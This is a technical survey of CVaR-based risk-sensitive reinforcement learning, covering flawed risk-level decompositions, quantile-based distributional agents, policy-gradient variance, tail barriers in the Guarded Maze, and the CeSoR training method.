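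In 2022, Ni and Lai proposed a risk-level decomposition for Entropic Value-at-Risk (EVaR). Hau and colleagues show that, unlike CVaR's, it fails even for a fixed policy. Their example has two equally likely rewards, 0 and 1, no choices, and α = 0.75. The proposed decomposition gives 0.33, while the true EVaR is about 0.14. Hau and colleagues derive a correct version for fixed policies, but it fails in the same way as CVaR's when the agent has to choose.

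### When the reported value is wrong

Hau and colleagues' example shows that the method can fail, but not what distinguishes the policies it evaluates incorrectly. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) answer this question for deterministic policies that choose actions based on the state and risk level. They define the evaluation gap as the value the method computes for a policy minus the policy's true static CVaR, and prove that this gap is never negative.

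To find the true CVaR, the adversary reweights whole episodes. The method reproduces this only if it can assign a risk level to every point of every episode so that three conditions hold:

1. The level starts at α and ends at α times the adversary's weight for that episode.
2. At each step, the average of the possible next levels, weighted by their transition probabilities, equals the current level.
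3. The action the policy takes at the assigned level is the action the agent actually took.

The gap is zero exactly when some worst-case reweighting meets all three conditions. A policy that ignores the risk level always meets the third condition, so the method evaluates such policies correctly.

Their main example is a larger problem from Hau and colleagues. An episode again leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and state 2 now pays 200. State 1 offers a safe action that pays 0, a middle action that pays −100 or 400 with equal probability, and a bold action with a higher mean. At α = 0.5, the middle action is best. The worst half of episodes under it consists of the 25% that return −100 and another 25% that return 200, so its CVaR is 50.

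The method instead returns a policy that takes the safe action in state 1 at risk levels up to 0.5 and the bold action above that. The risk level in state 1 is 0.5, so the agent takes the safe action. The reported value is 100, the average of 0 and 200. But the worst half of this policy's episodes all return 0, so its true CVaR is 0.

No assignment of risk levels can meet all three conditions. The tail contains every episode that passes through state 1, so the first two conditions require a risk level of 1 there. At that level the policy would take the bold action, so the third condition requires a level of 0.5 or less.

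This example is more damaging to the method than the first because a tie-break can't fix the failure. The safe and bold actions tie at a risk level of 0.5, but neither is the best choice, and the method's policy never takes the middle action. Godbout and Durand show that a policy over states and risk levels can still be optimal here. One that takes the middle action at levels of 0.5 and above has a reported value of 50, which is correct. The method doesn't choose it because the flawed policy has a reported value of 100.

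The reported value is still useful as an upper bound on the best static CVaR. The true CVaR of the returned policy is a lower bound, so a designer who evaluates that policy separately knows that the best CVaR lies between the two numbers, here 0 and 100. If they are equal, the policy is optimal.

### No single policy for every starting level

The promise of one policy for every α fails for a further reason, which applies to any algorithm that uses risk levels. In the same problem, the safe action is best for α below 0.375, the middle action from there to 0.6875, and the bold action above that. For each of these policies, Godbout and Durand calculate the risk level in state 1, which is the fraction of state 1's episodes that fall in the tail:

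| Starting tail level α | Best action in state 1 | Risk level in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Safe | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Middle | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | Bold | 0.5 |

A single policy would have to take all three actions in the same state at the same risk level. Godbout and Durand conclude that designers should train a separate policy for each tail level they care about.

They describe threshold methods as also limited to one starting level, but Bäuerle and Ott's solution works for every tail level if each starts from its own best threshold. In this problem the best threshold is 0 for α = 0.25 and 200 for α = 0.5, so the agent can tell the two cases apart by the threshold, which it cannot do by the risk level.

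Godbout and Durand still find risk levels appealing in practice, because the same grid from 0 to 1 works for any task. They leave open how common the evaluation gap is, and whether every optimal policy can be written in terms of risk levels so that the method evaluates it correctly. The examples prove that the method has no general guarantee, but they don't show how much CVaR it loses in typical tasks.

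### Treating the computed value as the objective

*Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* (Feinberg and Ding, 2026) keeps Chow and colleagues' value iteration but changes the objective. Hau and colleagues had refuted the optimality claims in an earlier version of the paper, along with those in other papers. The new version defines Dynamically augmented CVaR (DCVaR), a measure whose optimal value is exactly what the value iteration computes.

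The definition treats the problem as a game between the agent and an adversary called Nature. Static CVaR is the agent's mean return when Nature responds to its policy in the worst possible way. To choose that response, Nature may need to know what the agent will do later. In Hau and colleagues' example, Nature has to split the tail between the two states before the agent acts, and the worst split depends on whether the agent will gamble. DCVaR limits Nature to strategies that are optimal in the full game, where the agent can see the risk level and respond to it. These strategies don't depend on the agent's plans.

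Feinberg and Ding consider DCVaR more natural than static CVaR, and it is time-consistent. They also relate it to nested CVaR, which has the same equation except that the risk level resets to α at every step. DCVaR lets the level change with the agent's gains and losses, so the adversary's full budget does not multiply from step to step.

Their main result is an algorithm for acting on DCVaR. The agent knows the risk level only at the start. Nature chooses the later levels, and its choice may not be unique. The algorithm therefore tracks the slope of y × V(s, y) with respect to y and uses it to find either the current level or a range of levels with the same optimal actions. After a reward r, the slope u becomes (u − r)/γ. This is the same update that Bäuerle and Ott use for the remaining threshold, so an agent following the best DCVaR policy also has to keep track of its rewards. For tasks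 of fixed length, the value functions usually consist of straight segments, and small problems can be solved exactly without a grid.

The drawback is that DCVaR no longer measures the average of the worst α fraction of episodes. In Hau and colleagues' first example, Nature's only optimal split puts 0.6 of the tail in state 1, and both policies then have a DCVaR of 4. DCVaR therefore gives the sure 0 and the gamble the same value, although their static CVaRs are 0 and −14. In the three-action problem at α = 0.5, the safe action has a DCVaR of 100 and the middle one has 50, so DCVaR ranks them in the opposite order from static CVaR.

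Feinberg and Ding point out that DCVaR bounds static CVaR. When higher returns are better, it is an upper bound. A designer can therefore use it to show that a policy is close to the best possible, but not to guarantee that the policy's worst episodes are acceptable.

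## 2017 to 2022: CVaR from learned return distributions

Distributional reinforcement learning, which became popular after 2017, learns the whole distribution of future returns for every action in each state, where ordinary methods learn only the mean. It does this instead of adding a number to each state, as threshold and risk-level methods do. CVaR is then an average over part of the learned distribution and takes very little computation. The approach worked on video games and robots, but in 2022 Lim and Malik showed that the usual way of choosing actions with it optimises neither static nor nested CVaR in general.

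### Fitting quantiles one step at a time

Let Z(s, a) be the random return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It has a Bellman equation of its own:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma\,Z(s',a')$$

The D means that the two sides have the same distribution, though not necessarily the same value in any one episode. A program needs a finite description of Z. C51, a 2017 algorithm by Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, used a fixed list of possible returns and learned their probabilities. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) instead fixed the probabilities at 1/N each and learned the values of the N returns, θ₁ to θ_N, so that θ_i estimates the quantile at level τ_i = (i − 0.5)/N.

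They fitted the quantiles by quantile regression, a statistical method better known in economics. After a step with reward r, the algorithm draws a return z′ from the current estimate for the next state and adjusts each quantile, with a small step size η:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\big(\tau_i - \mathbf{1}_{\{r + \gamma z' < \theta_i\}}\big)$$

At level 0.05, the estimate rises by 0.05η when the sampled return is at or above it and falls by 0.95η when the return is below it. These movements balance when 5% of returns fall below the estimate, which defines the 5% quantile. The 2017 paper gives the right formula, but its text swaps the two weights. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) explains them correctly.

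Each step of each episode updates all N quantiles, and the agent can reuse steps from old episodes, whereas the CVaR policy gradient learns only from the worst α fraction of each new batch. But separately fitted quantiles can end up in the wrong order, with the 10% quantile above the 20% one, for example. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions later variants that prevent this.

### Averaging the lowest quantiles

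The 2017 agent used its quantiles only to calculate a mean. To use CVaR instead, the agent averages the quantiles below α and takes the action with the highest result:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z(s,a)\big) \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i \le \alpha N}\theta_i(s,a)$$

With 200 quantiles, as in the 2017 experiments, CVaR at α = 0.05 is the average of ten numbers.

The number of quantiles limits how rare an event the agent can represent. With N = 200, the lowest quantile level is 0.0025. In the earlier example, the loss is 1,000 in one episode in 10,000 and 10 otherwise, so all 200 exact quantiles are losses of 10. The estimated CVaR at 0.05 is therefore 10 instead of 11.98, even if the agent has seen the catastrophe many times.

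*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) removed the fixed levels. Its neural network takes a level τ as an extra input and outputs the quantile at that level. The agent estimates a mean by drawing 32 levels at random between 0 and 1 and averaging the outputs. It estimates CVaR the same way, but draws the levels between 0 and α. Other risk measures need only a different way of drawing levels, so the team could easily test several.

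They compared these measures on six Atari games. CVaR at α = 0.1 and one other risk-averse setting clearly beat the risk-neutral agent on Asterix and Assault, but CVaR did worse than the risk-neutral agent on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking version of Wang's measure did clearly worse than the risk-neutral agent on three of the six games. They judged all the agents by average score, so the results don't show whether optimising CVaR improved CVaR. They suggested that caution may keep the player alive longer, which earns more points in many games.

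### Robots and simulated patients

Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019) used the same idea in *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* to train robot arms to pick objects out of a bin from camera images. A successful grasp earned 1 point, a failed one earned nothing, and each step subtracted 0.01. For the tests on real robots, they trained every policy on the same recordings of about 560,000 earlier episodes and gave each policy 210 attempts.

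| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method, no distribution | 90.3% | 70.0% |
| Distribution, acting on the mean | 92.8% | 82.0% |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 93.8% | 85.2% |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 93.3% | |
| Wang's measure, risk-averse | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Wang's measure, risk-seeking | 89.8% | 78.1% |

Most of the improvement on real robots came from learning a distribution. Using CVaR added seven successful grasps out of 210. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. Wang's measure, which gives every quantile some weight, did slightly better than CVaR in both settings. In simulation, performance at α = 0.25 fluctuated during training because the agent was drawn towards ending the episode immediately, which carried no penalty.

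The CVaR agent dropped badly held objects to grasp them again, and the risk-averse agents sometimes kept searching for an ideal grip on a paper cup sleeve without attempting a grasp. The reward may explain this behavior. At α = 0.4, CVaR can give a failure up to 2.5 times its usual weight, while the penalty for an extra step taken in every episode stays the same, so the agent has more reason to spend time avoiding failure. Three risk-averse policies broke one gripper finger in total, three risk-neutral policies broke eight, and the risk-seeking policy broke four. Bodnar and colleagues note that these numbers are too small to be statistically significant.

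Learned return distributions describe the randomness of the task but leave out the agent's uncertainty about it. An agent may therefore avoid a good action because its first few attempts went badly. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by making rarely tried actions look better than the data suggest. For an action tried n times, the method moves a probability of c/√n, where c is a constant, from the worst outcomes to the best possible return.

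With c = 1 and n = 100, the method moves a probability of 0.1. For the earlier bold policy with ten equally likely returns, this removes the return of −40. The two worst returns are then −10 and 4, so the estimated CVaR at α = 0.2 rises from −25 to −3. After 10,000 attempts, the method moves only 0.01, and the estimate is close to −25 again.

They tested the method at α = 0.25 on a machine-replacement problem and on simulators of HIV and diabetes treatment. For diabetes, they tuned the settings on one simulated patient and tested them on three others. The table compares how often blood sugar became dangerously high or low during learning with this method and with an agent that explores by sometimes acting at random.

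| Simulated patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% of episodes | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The agent still has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, and Keramati and colleagues recommend the method only where poor outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. They also acknowledge in a footnote that their agent can miss the best policy because it ignores the rewards collected so far.

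### The same alpha in every state

In each state, these agents take the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR at the original α. The Gagne and Dayan agent that turned back when it slipped towards the lava followed the same rule. Lim and Malik proved with two small MDPs that the rule can miss the best policy for static CVaR and the best policy for nested CVaR.

With suitable numbers, their MDPs become two coin games. In both, the player wins 1 if at least one of two tosses comes up heads, and 0 otherwise. In the late-choice game, a player whose first toss is tails can take a sure 0.1 instead of tossing again. In the early-choice game, the player can take a sure 0.1 instead of playing. A player who never takes the 0.1 gets 0 with probability 0.25 and 1 with probability 0.75, so the static CVaR of the return at α = 0.4 is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.4 = 0.375.

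| Objective or rule at α = 0.4 | Late choice | Early choice |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | Toss | Toss |
| Nested CVaR | Sure 0.1 | Sure 0.1 |
| Same α applied to the remaining return | Sure 0.1 | Toss |

In the late-choice game, the second toss on its own returns 0 half the time, so its CVaR at 0.4 is 0 and the rule selects the sure 0.1. This reduces the static CVaR of the whole game from 0.375 to 0.1. In the early-choice game, the rule selects playing because the CVaR of both tosses together is 0.375. Nested CVaR is computed one toss at a time and equals 0, so an agent maximizing it would decline. No amount of training data would change the rule's choices, which match nested CVaR in the late-choice game and static CVaR in the early-choice game.

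### Carrying a threshold through the episode

Lim and Malik's correction uses Bäuerle and Ott's remaining threshold but keeps a single return distribution for each state and action:

1. At the start, take the action with the highest CVaR and set the threshold b to the α-quantile of its return.
2. After each reward r, replace b with (b − r)/γ.
3. In each later state, take the action with the smallest average shortfall below b, which is the average of (b − θ_i)₊ over its quantiles.

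The agent uses the same comparison when it updates its quantiles in training. In the late-choice game, an agent with the correct distributions starts with b = 1, and b is still 1 after it loses the first toss. The average shortfall is 0.5 with a second toss and 0.9 with the sure payment, so the agent tosses again.

Lim and Malik prove that the procedure follows the best policy for static CVaR if that policy is unique and depends only on the current state, and if the agent has already learned the policy's return distributions. Under further conditions on the thresholds, training also leaves those distributions unchanged. Lim and Malik leave open whether training reaches them from other starting points.

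The late-choice game shows how it can fail to. Suppose the agent currently expects to take the sure 0.1 after losing the first toss. Its estimated return is then 0.1 or 1 with equal probability, so the threshold is 0.1. The sure payment never falls below 0.1, while the second toss falls short of it by 0.05 on average, so the agent takes the payment and its estimates don't change.

In experiments, the correction improved on the uncorrected rule. One task had three successive choices between a payment with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Among policies that ignore past rewards, always choosing the riskier payment is best once α is a little above 0.6, because good and bad luck partly cancel over three payments. At the last choice, the uncorrected rule evaluates only that payment, so it picks the riskier one only when α is above 0.8. The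 corrected method had a higher CVaR at every level of α tested.

Lim and Malik also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using simulated prices based on ten large US companies. The corrected method did better on both simulated prices and real ones from 2016 to 2019, especially at low α. The test on real prices had only ten 100-day episodes per stock, so each stock's tail at α = 0.1 was a single episode. On Asterix, with α = 0.25 and three training runs, the uncorrected rule had a lower CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, and the corrected rule did better than both overall.

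### Making the learned distribution depend on the threshold

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) point out that Lim and Malik's method uses the threshold to choose actions but not to predict returns. When the best policy depends on past rewards, agents with different thresholds can have different future returns from the same state, but the method stores only one distribution for all of them.

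Their agent, DηN, takes the remaining threshold as an input to its quantile network. At the start of an episode, it searches a grid of thresholds for the one that gives the highest CVaR, so one trained agent can handle every tail level. They prove that the underlying method can get as close as desired to the best static CVaR. Accuracy is still harder to achieve at small α, because the threshold formula divides the expected shortfall below the threshold by α. At α = 0.05, an error of 0.01 in that shortfall can change CVaR by 0.2.

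Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the agent on a 4 × 4 grid with a safe exit and a more valuable exit next to cells that deduct 2 points half of the time. Over 30 training runs, the agents mostly chose the safe exit at low α and the risky one more often as α rose. The test did not compare the agent with another method, and some episodes ended with a return of 0, which is a poor result at any tail level. The researchers trace these failures to small errors in the estimated returns. The agent can wrongly conclude that every action will meet its threshold and then move at random. Discounting raises the amount it still needs at every step, until no exit is worth enough.

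Other recent work uses learned quantiles to limit risk while pursuing a separate objective. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains a quantile network on future costs and uses it to estimate their CVaR.

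## 2020 to 2023: the cost of learning from a few bad episodes

The CVaR policy gradient discards all but the worst α fraction of each batch, which causes two problems. The gradient is estimated from only a few episodes, so it varies a lot from batch to batch. A good strategy may also never influence training, because its episodes always fall outside the tail. Greenberg and colleagues analysed both problems in 2022 and called the second one blindness to success. More data reduces the variance but does not prevent blindness to success.

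### Four episodes out of 400

A batch of 400 episodes has 20 tail episodes at α = 0.05 and four at α = 0.01. One of those four sets the cutoff, so its weight is zero and only the other three determine the update.

The same problem arises in supervised learning. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, trained models to minimise the CVaR of their losses. In a random mini-batch, only about a fraction α of the examples has a non-zero gradient, and each of those gradients is multiplied by 1/α. With 100 examples and α = 0.05, about five examples contribute gradients, each multiplied by 20. Curi and colleagues think the resulting variance is a likely reason the standard method fails on deep neural networks. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) describes a similar effect in algorithms that control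 the variance by enlarging their samples during training. The variance typically grows as the tail narrows, so the samples have to grow faster than they would for the mean.

Tamar and colleagues show the size of the effect with a normally distributed return that has mean θ and standard deviation 1. The true gradient is 1 at every tail level. The table gives the standard error of the gradient estimate, assuming the exact VaR is known. The first row is the ordinary policy gradient, with the mean return as its baseline.

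| Tail level α | Tail episodes in 400 | Standard error with 400 episodes | Episodes for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.07 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 0.17 | 1,200 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.34 | 4,500 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.74 | 22,000 |

With a fixed amount of experience, a designer has to choose between many noisy updates and fewer, less noisy ones. In a road-navigation task at α = 0.05, Mead and colleagues gave each method about 400,000 steps. They used 400 updates of 1,000 steps each to train for the mean, and 66 updates of 6,000 steps each for the CVaR policy gradient. The CVaR policy gradient learned the task, but much more slowly than the other CVaR methods they tested.

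### What sampling from the tail would save

Suppose the agent could run only episodes from the tail. For a single parameter, let X = (R − q)g be what a tail episode contributes to the gradient, and let G be the true gradient, which is the mean of X over the tail. Under ordinary sampling, an episode contributes X/α if it falls in the tail, which has probability α, and zero otherwise. The variance of the estimate from one episode is

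$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{tail}}[X^2] - G^2$$

If every episode comes from the tail, each one contributes X, and the variance is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tail}}[X^2] - G^2$$

Multiplying the first expression by α gives the mean of X² minus αG², which is at least as large as the second expression. This is Greenberg and colleagues' Proposition 1:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{tail sampling}} \le \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ordinary sampling}}$$

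Therefore, 400 tail episodes are as informative as at least 8,000 ordinary ones at α = 0.05, and at least 40,000 at α = 0.01. The gain is larger in the normal example, where the variance falls by a factor of about 34 at α = 0.05 and 180 at α = 0.01.

The proposition assumes that the VaR estimate has negligible error and that the agent can sample exactly from the tail. But nobody knows before running an episode whether it will be in the tail, and the tail changes as the policy improves. A designer with a simulator can make bad conditions more common, for example by posting the guard in the maze more often. But a low return may also come from the agent's own random actions, which those conditions don't control. Greenberg and colleagues therefore expect a saving smaller than a factor of 1/α in practice.

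### How much of the cost is unavoidable

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) studies how much regret any algorithm must accumulate while it learns. Regret is the best achievable CVaR minus the CVaR of the policy the agent used, summed over K episodes. All returns lie between 0 and 1.

The hardest cases involve actions that are difficult to tell apart. One action returns 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise. The worst α fraction of its returns is all zeros, so its CVaR is 0. A slightly better action returns 0 with probability α − ε and has a CVaR of ε/α.

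At α = 0.05, an action that fails 5% of the time has a CVaR of 0, and one that fails 4.5% of the time has a CVaR of 0.1. In 2,000 attempts at each, the agent can expect 100 failures from the first and 90 from the second. Each count has a standard deviation of about 10, so the difference is hard to detect. At α = 0.01, the same gap in CVaR corresponds to failure rates of 1% and 0.9%, and the agent needs 10,000 attempts at each action to expect the same counts. The number of attempts grows as 1/α because the failures the agent needs to observe become rarer in proportion to α.

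For any algorithm and any α below 0.5, Wang and colleagues prove that there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{24e}\sqrt{\frac{S(A-1)K}{\alpha}}$$

once K is large enough. S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 raises this minimum by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Keeping the average regret per episode unchanged would take five times as many episodes.

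Wang and colleagues also designed an algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, whose regret comes close to the minimum. It tracks the remaining threshold, as Bäuerle and Ott's method does, and favours actions it has rarely tried. Up to logarithms and smaller terms, its regret grows as √(SAK)/α in general, and as √(SAK/α), which matches the minimum, if the density of returns never falls below some positive level. The first rate is larger by a factor of 4.5 at α = 0.05 and 10 at α = 0.01.

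*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* removed the condition on the density in 2026 without changing the algorithm. The proof avoids having to locate the quantile. A threshold of zero always gives the threshold formula a value of zero, so the threshold b that the algorithm picks must do at least as well by its own estimates:

$$b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,(\text{estimated mean shortfall}) \ge 0$$

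The estimated mean shortfall is therefore at most αb, and so at most α. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 never exceeds its mean, so the variance of the shortfall is also at most α, apart from estimation error. The earlier general proof bounded this variance by 1.

The smaller terms in the new bound still grow as 1/α. Ignoring logarithms, they become negligible only after about S²A²H⁴/α² episodes in most small problems, where H is the number of steps per episode. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, that is 6.4 billion episodes. The theory therefore settles the long-run growth rate but is much less informative about a realistic amount of training.

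At least in the hardest problems, the objective itself thus requires about 1/α times as many episodes. The variance of the CVaR policy gradient grows at the same rate, so a better estimator could not remove this dependence on α without changing which episodes the agent sees. Other inefficiencies do come from the estimator. CVaR-UCBVI uses every episode to learn the transition probabilities, while the CVaR policy gradient discards the good ones. CVaR-UCBVI also keeps exploring until it approaches the best CVaR, but the policy gradient can stop improving long before that.

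### Tail barriers

In many tasks, all failures score the same. An agent that wanders around a maze until time runs out, for example, loses the same number of points each time. Greenberg and colleagues call this a "tail barrier". A policy has a β-tail barrier if all its quantiles up to β are equal, so that the worst β fraction of its returns are identical.

If β is larger than α, the cutoff for CVaR normally lies at the barrier. Episodes above the cutoff have zero weight because they are outside the tail, and so do episodes at the barrier, because their returns equal the estimated cutoff, q̂. No return is lower than q̂, so the gradient is exactly zero and the policy doesn't change.

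The zero is not an estimation error. Suppose an agent gets −32 when it fails and 2 when it succeeds:

| Failure rate | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −28.6 | −32 |
| 50% | −15.0 | −32 |
| 10% | −1.4 | −32 |
| 5% | 0.3 | −32 |
| 2% | 1.3 | −11.6 |
| 0% | 2.0 | 2 |

The mean rises with every reduction in failures, but CVaR stays at −32 until the failure rate drops below 5%. Its gradient is therefore zero for the first 85 percentage points of improvement, so a method that follows the gradient can't make that progress. This flat region is a property of CVaR itself, but it stalls only methods that rely on small local improvements.

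Theories that assume continuous returns leave this problem out because such returns don't tie. Luo and Delage repeated this point in 2026 and still listed discarded episodes, blindness to success and vanishing gradients as limitations of the CVaR policy gradient.

### The chance of escaping

A batch can get past the barrier by luck. If fewer than αN of its N episodes fail, the estimated cutoff lies above the barrier, the failed episodes get negative weights and the policy moves. Greenberg and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits the probability that this happens at least once in n updates:

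$$P(\text{escape}) \le n\,e^{-2N(\beta - \alpha)^2}$$

The proof starts with a single batch, in which βN episodes fail on average. An escape therefore requires the observed failure rate to fall below the true rate by more than β − α. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the probability of such a shortfall is at most the exponential term. If there is no escape, the gradient is zero, so the next batch comes from the same policy and has the same small chance of escape. Adding up these chances over n updates gives the factor n.

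Greenberg and colleagues give an example with N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25. The average batch has 100 failures, and an escape requires a batch with fewer than 20. The exponential term is e⁻³², or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the probability of an escape at any point in a million updates is below one in ten million.

Larger batches, the usual remedy for a noisy gradient, make this problem worse. They bring the observed failure rate closer to the true one, so an escape becomes less likely. Doubling N to 800 reduces the exponential term to e⁻⁶⁴. With only 40 episodes, an escape requires a batch with at most one failure, which happens about once in 7,000 batches.

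The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for narrow barriers. With β = 0.1 and the same N and α, the exponential term is 0.135, so the bound exceeds 1 after eight updates. The theorem also assumes that the policy stops moving when the gradient is zero. Greenberg and colleagues trained with Adam, a common optimiser that carries some of each update over into later ones. This momentum kept the policy moving for a while but did not help it escape, because the momentum came from earlier gradients that had pushed the agent towards the barrier.

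### The training run in the maze

In the Guarded Maze, the best policy for CVaR takes the long path, which avoids the guard. Greenberg and colleagues trained the standard CVaR policy gradient at α = 0.05 for 250 updates, with 400 episodes per batch. At first, the agent reached the target by the short path in about 70% of episodes and by the long path in about 10%, because it was untrained and moved at random.

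The early updates taught the agent to avoid the short path, because episodes with high guard fees fell in the worst 5%. As a result, the share of long-path episodes rose, reaching about 50% around the 15th batch. However, no long-path episode was ever among the worst 5%, so no update directly made the long path more likely.

After about ten updates, none of the worst 5% of episodes in most batches reached the guard or the target. Each returned exactly −32, so the gradient was zero. By the 30th batch, as many as 90% of episodes ended this way, which is a 0.9-tail barrier. In the final tests, the agent's mean and CVaR were both −32. That CVaR was better than the short path's but far below the long path's −7, so training had stopped at a poor local optimum.

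Greenberg and colleagues also tested agents that learn return distributions with a quantile network:

| Training method | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient for the mean | 4 | −63 |
| Quantile network for the mean | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Quantile network for the mean, CVaR used only to choose actions afterwards | −32 | −39 |
| Quantile network with CVaR throughout | −32 | −32 |

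The last agent got the same returns as the CVaR policy gradient, even though it learned from all its episodes. Using more of the data is therefore not enough if the agent still judges its actions only by their lowest returns.

### Why a warm start did not help

Another possible remedy is to train for the mean first, so that the agent can already reach the target when CVaR training begins. Tamar and colleagues started this way in their Tetris experiment, and the agent then became more cautious. But in the maze, training for the mean teaches the agent to take the short path, which leaves CVaR training with few or no episodes of the long path to learn from.

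Greenberg and colleagues saw this in a run that started at α = 1 and lowered α gradually. Early updates included the long-path episodes, but the agent came to prefer the short path because it had the higher mean. By the time α was low enough for the guard's fees to outweigh the detour, the agent had stopped taking the long path. Mead and colleagues also warn about starting with the mean when the two best policies are very different. Greenberg and colleagues solved the problem by combining the gradual change in α with more frequent sampling of bad conditions.

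### Driving and server allocation

In the driving game, the agent loses points for colliding with the leading car or falling too far behind it. Greenberg and colleagues trained each agent for 500 updates. The CVaR methods used α = 0.01, which means they optimized the average return over the worst 1% of episodes. The standard CVaR policy gradient had a worse CVaR than the policy gradient for the mean. It kept too far behind the leader, while the agent trained for the mean followed more closely and had rare accidents.

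Greenberg and colleagues kept the version of each CVaR policy that had the best validation CVaR during training, so a poor final update can't explain the result. Their combined remedy reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the two standard methods. Each half did worse alone, which suggests that both variance and blindness to success contributed. However, their error estimates cover variation between test episodes, not between training runs, so it is unclear how often the standard method would do worse if training were repeated.

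The result was different in the server task, where the cost includes both servers and users' waiting time. The reported percentages imply that the standard CVaR policy gradient reduced the CVaR of the cost by about a third compared with training for the mean, but raised the average cost by about 60%. Its policy kept eight servers running at all times. The combined remedy usually kept five and added more during a surge, which reduced both the CVaR and the average cost compared with the standard method.

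### Failures in other experiments

Luo and colleagues found the same failure in their own version of the maze in 2024. An agent that reached neither the goal nor the guarded square always got the same low return, and the gradient vanished early in training. The results are averages of ten training runs.

The failure also occurs without a limit on the penalty for wandering. In Mead and colleagues' version, an agent that wanders until the episode ends has a CVaR of about −151, far worse than the −54 for the short path. Yet in six runs with the standard CVaR policy gradient, the agent never learned to reach the goal. They also tested a version based on PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update and learns to predict returns. In six runs, that agent found the long path twice, settled on the short path once and never learned to reach the goal in the other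 three.

In Luo and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, the CVaR policy gradient learned to balance a pendulum while avoiding a region with noisy rewards. With a running robot and a four-legged one, it failed to learn to move away from the noisy region, and both robots stayed close to where they started. Each batch for these two robots had only three tail episodes, at most two of which contributed to the update. With so few episodes, variance could have prevented learning even without a tail barrier.

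## 2022 to 2026: methods that use the discarded episodes

Since 2022, researchers have proposed several ways to use the episodes that the standard CVaR policy gradient discards. The methods change the training conditions, the policy, the rewards or how the gradient is estimated. Each beat the standard method in the paper that introduced it, but later comparisons did not always confirm the advantage.

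### CeSoR: dangerous conditions and a gradual alpha

An agent can get a low return because conditions are bad, such as when an expensive guard is present, or because it acts badly, such as when it wanders around the maze. Greenberg and colleagues wanted the agent to train under bad conditions while learning from good actions. Their method, CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), combines a schedule that sets the tail level with a sampler that selects the conditions.

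If training lasts M updates, update m uses the tail level

$$\alpha_m = \max\Big(\alpha,\ 1 - (1-\alpha)\,\frac{m}{0.8\,M}\Big)$$

Training starts with α close to 1, so almost every episode is used, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of the updates. A tail barrier stalls the gradient only if it is wider than the current α, so this can't happen early in training.

The sampler makes dangerous conditions more common. The designer first chooses which conditions training can vary. In the maze, these are the guard's probability, normally 0.2, and the mean fee, normally 32. After each batch, the sampler resets both numbers to match the worst episodes. If 70% of those episodes, after weighting, had a guard, the new probability is 0.7. This is the cross-entropy method, an established technique for simulating rare events. Which conditions are dangerous can change as the agent improves, so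 a fifth of every batch still uses the original numbers.

Each oversampled episode gets a weight that corrects for the altered conditions, as in Tamar and colleagues' importance sampling. Exact weights would cancel the oversampling on average, so its only effect would be a less noisy gradient. But Greenberg and colleagues keep the weights between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, and this limit can itself make the agent more cautious. Suppose the sampler has raised the guard's probability to 0.6 and the mean fee to 64. A crossing with a fee of 100 should get a weight of 0.14 but gets 0.2. Over a whole batch, including ordinary episodes, the average fee then appears to be about 8.9 points instead of 6.4. The long path loses about 8.4 points to the detour, so it would look better even at α = 1.

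The maze required both the sampler and the schedule. With the sampler alone, the agent did not discover the long path, and with the schedule alone, it took the short one. Once the agent avoided the guard, the conditions no longer affected its returns, and the sampler's parameters drifted back towards their original values.

In the driving game, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% at α = 0.01. Its sampler made the leading car turn and brake hard more often, so the average training episode became about as bad as the worst 1% of ordinary ones. The trained agent kept a safer distance than the agent trained for the mean, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the other agent's rare accidents.

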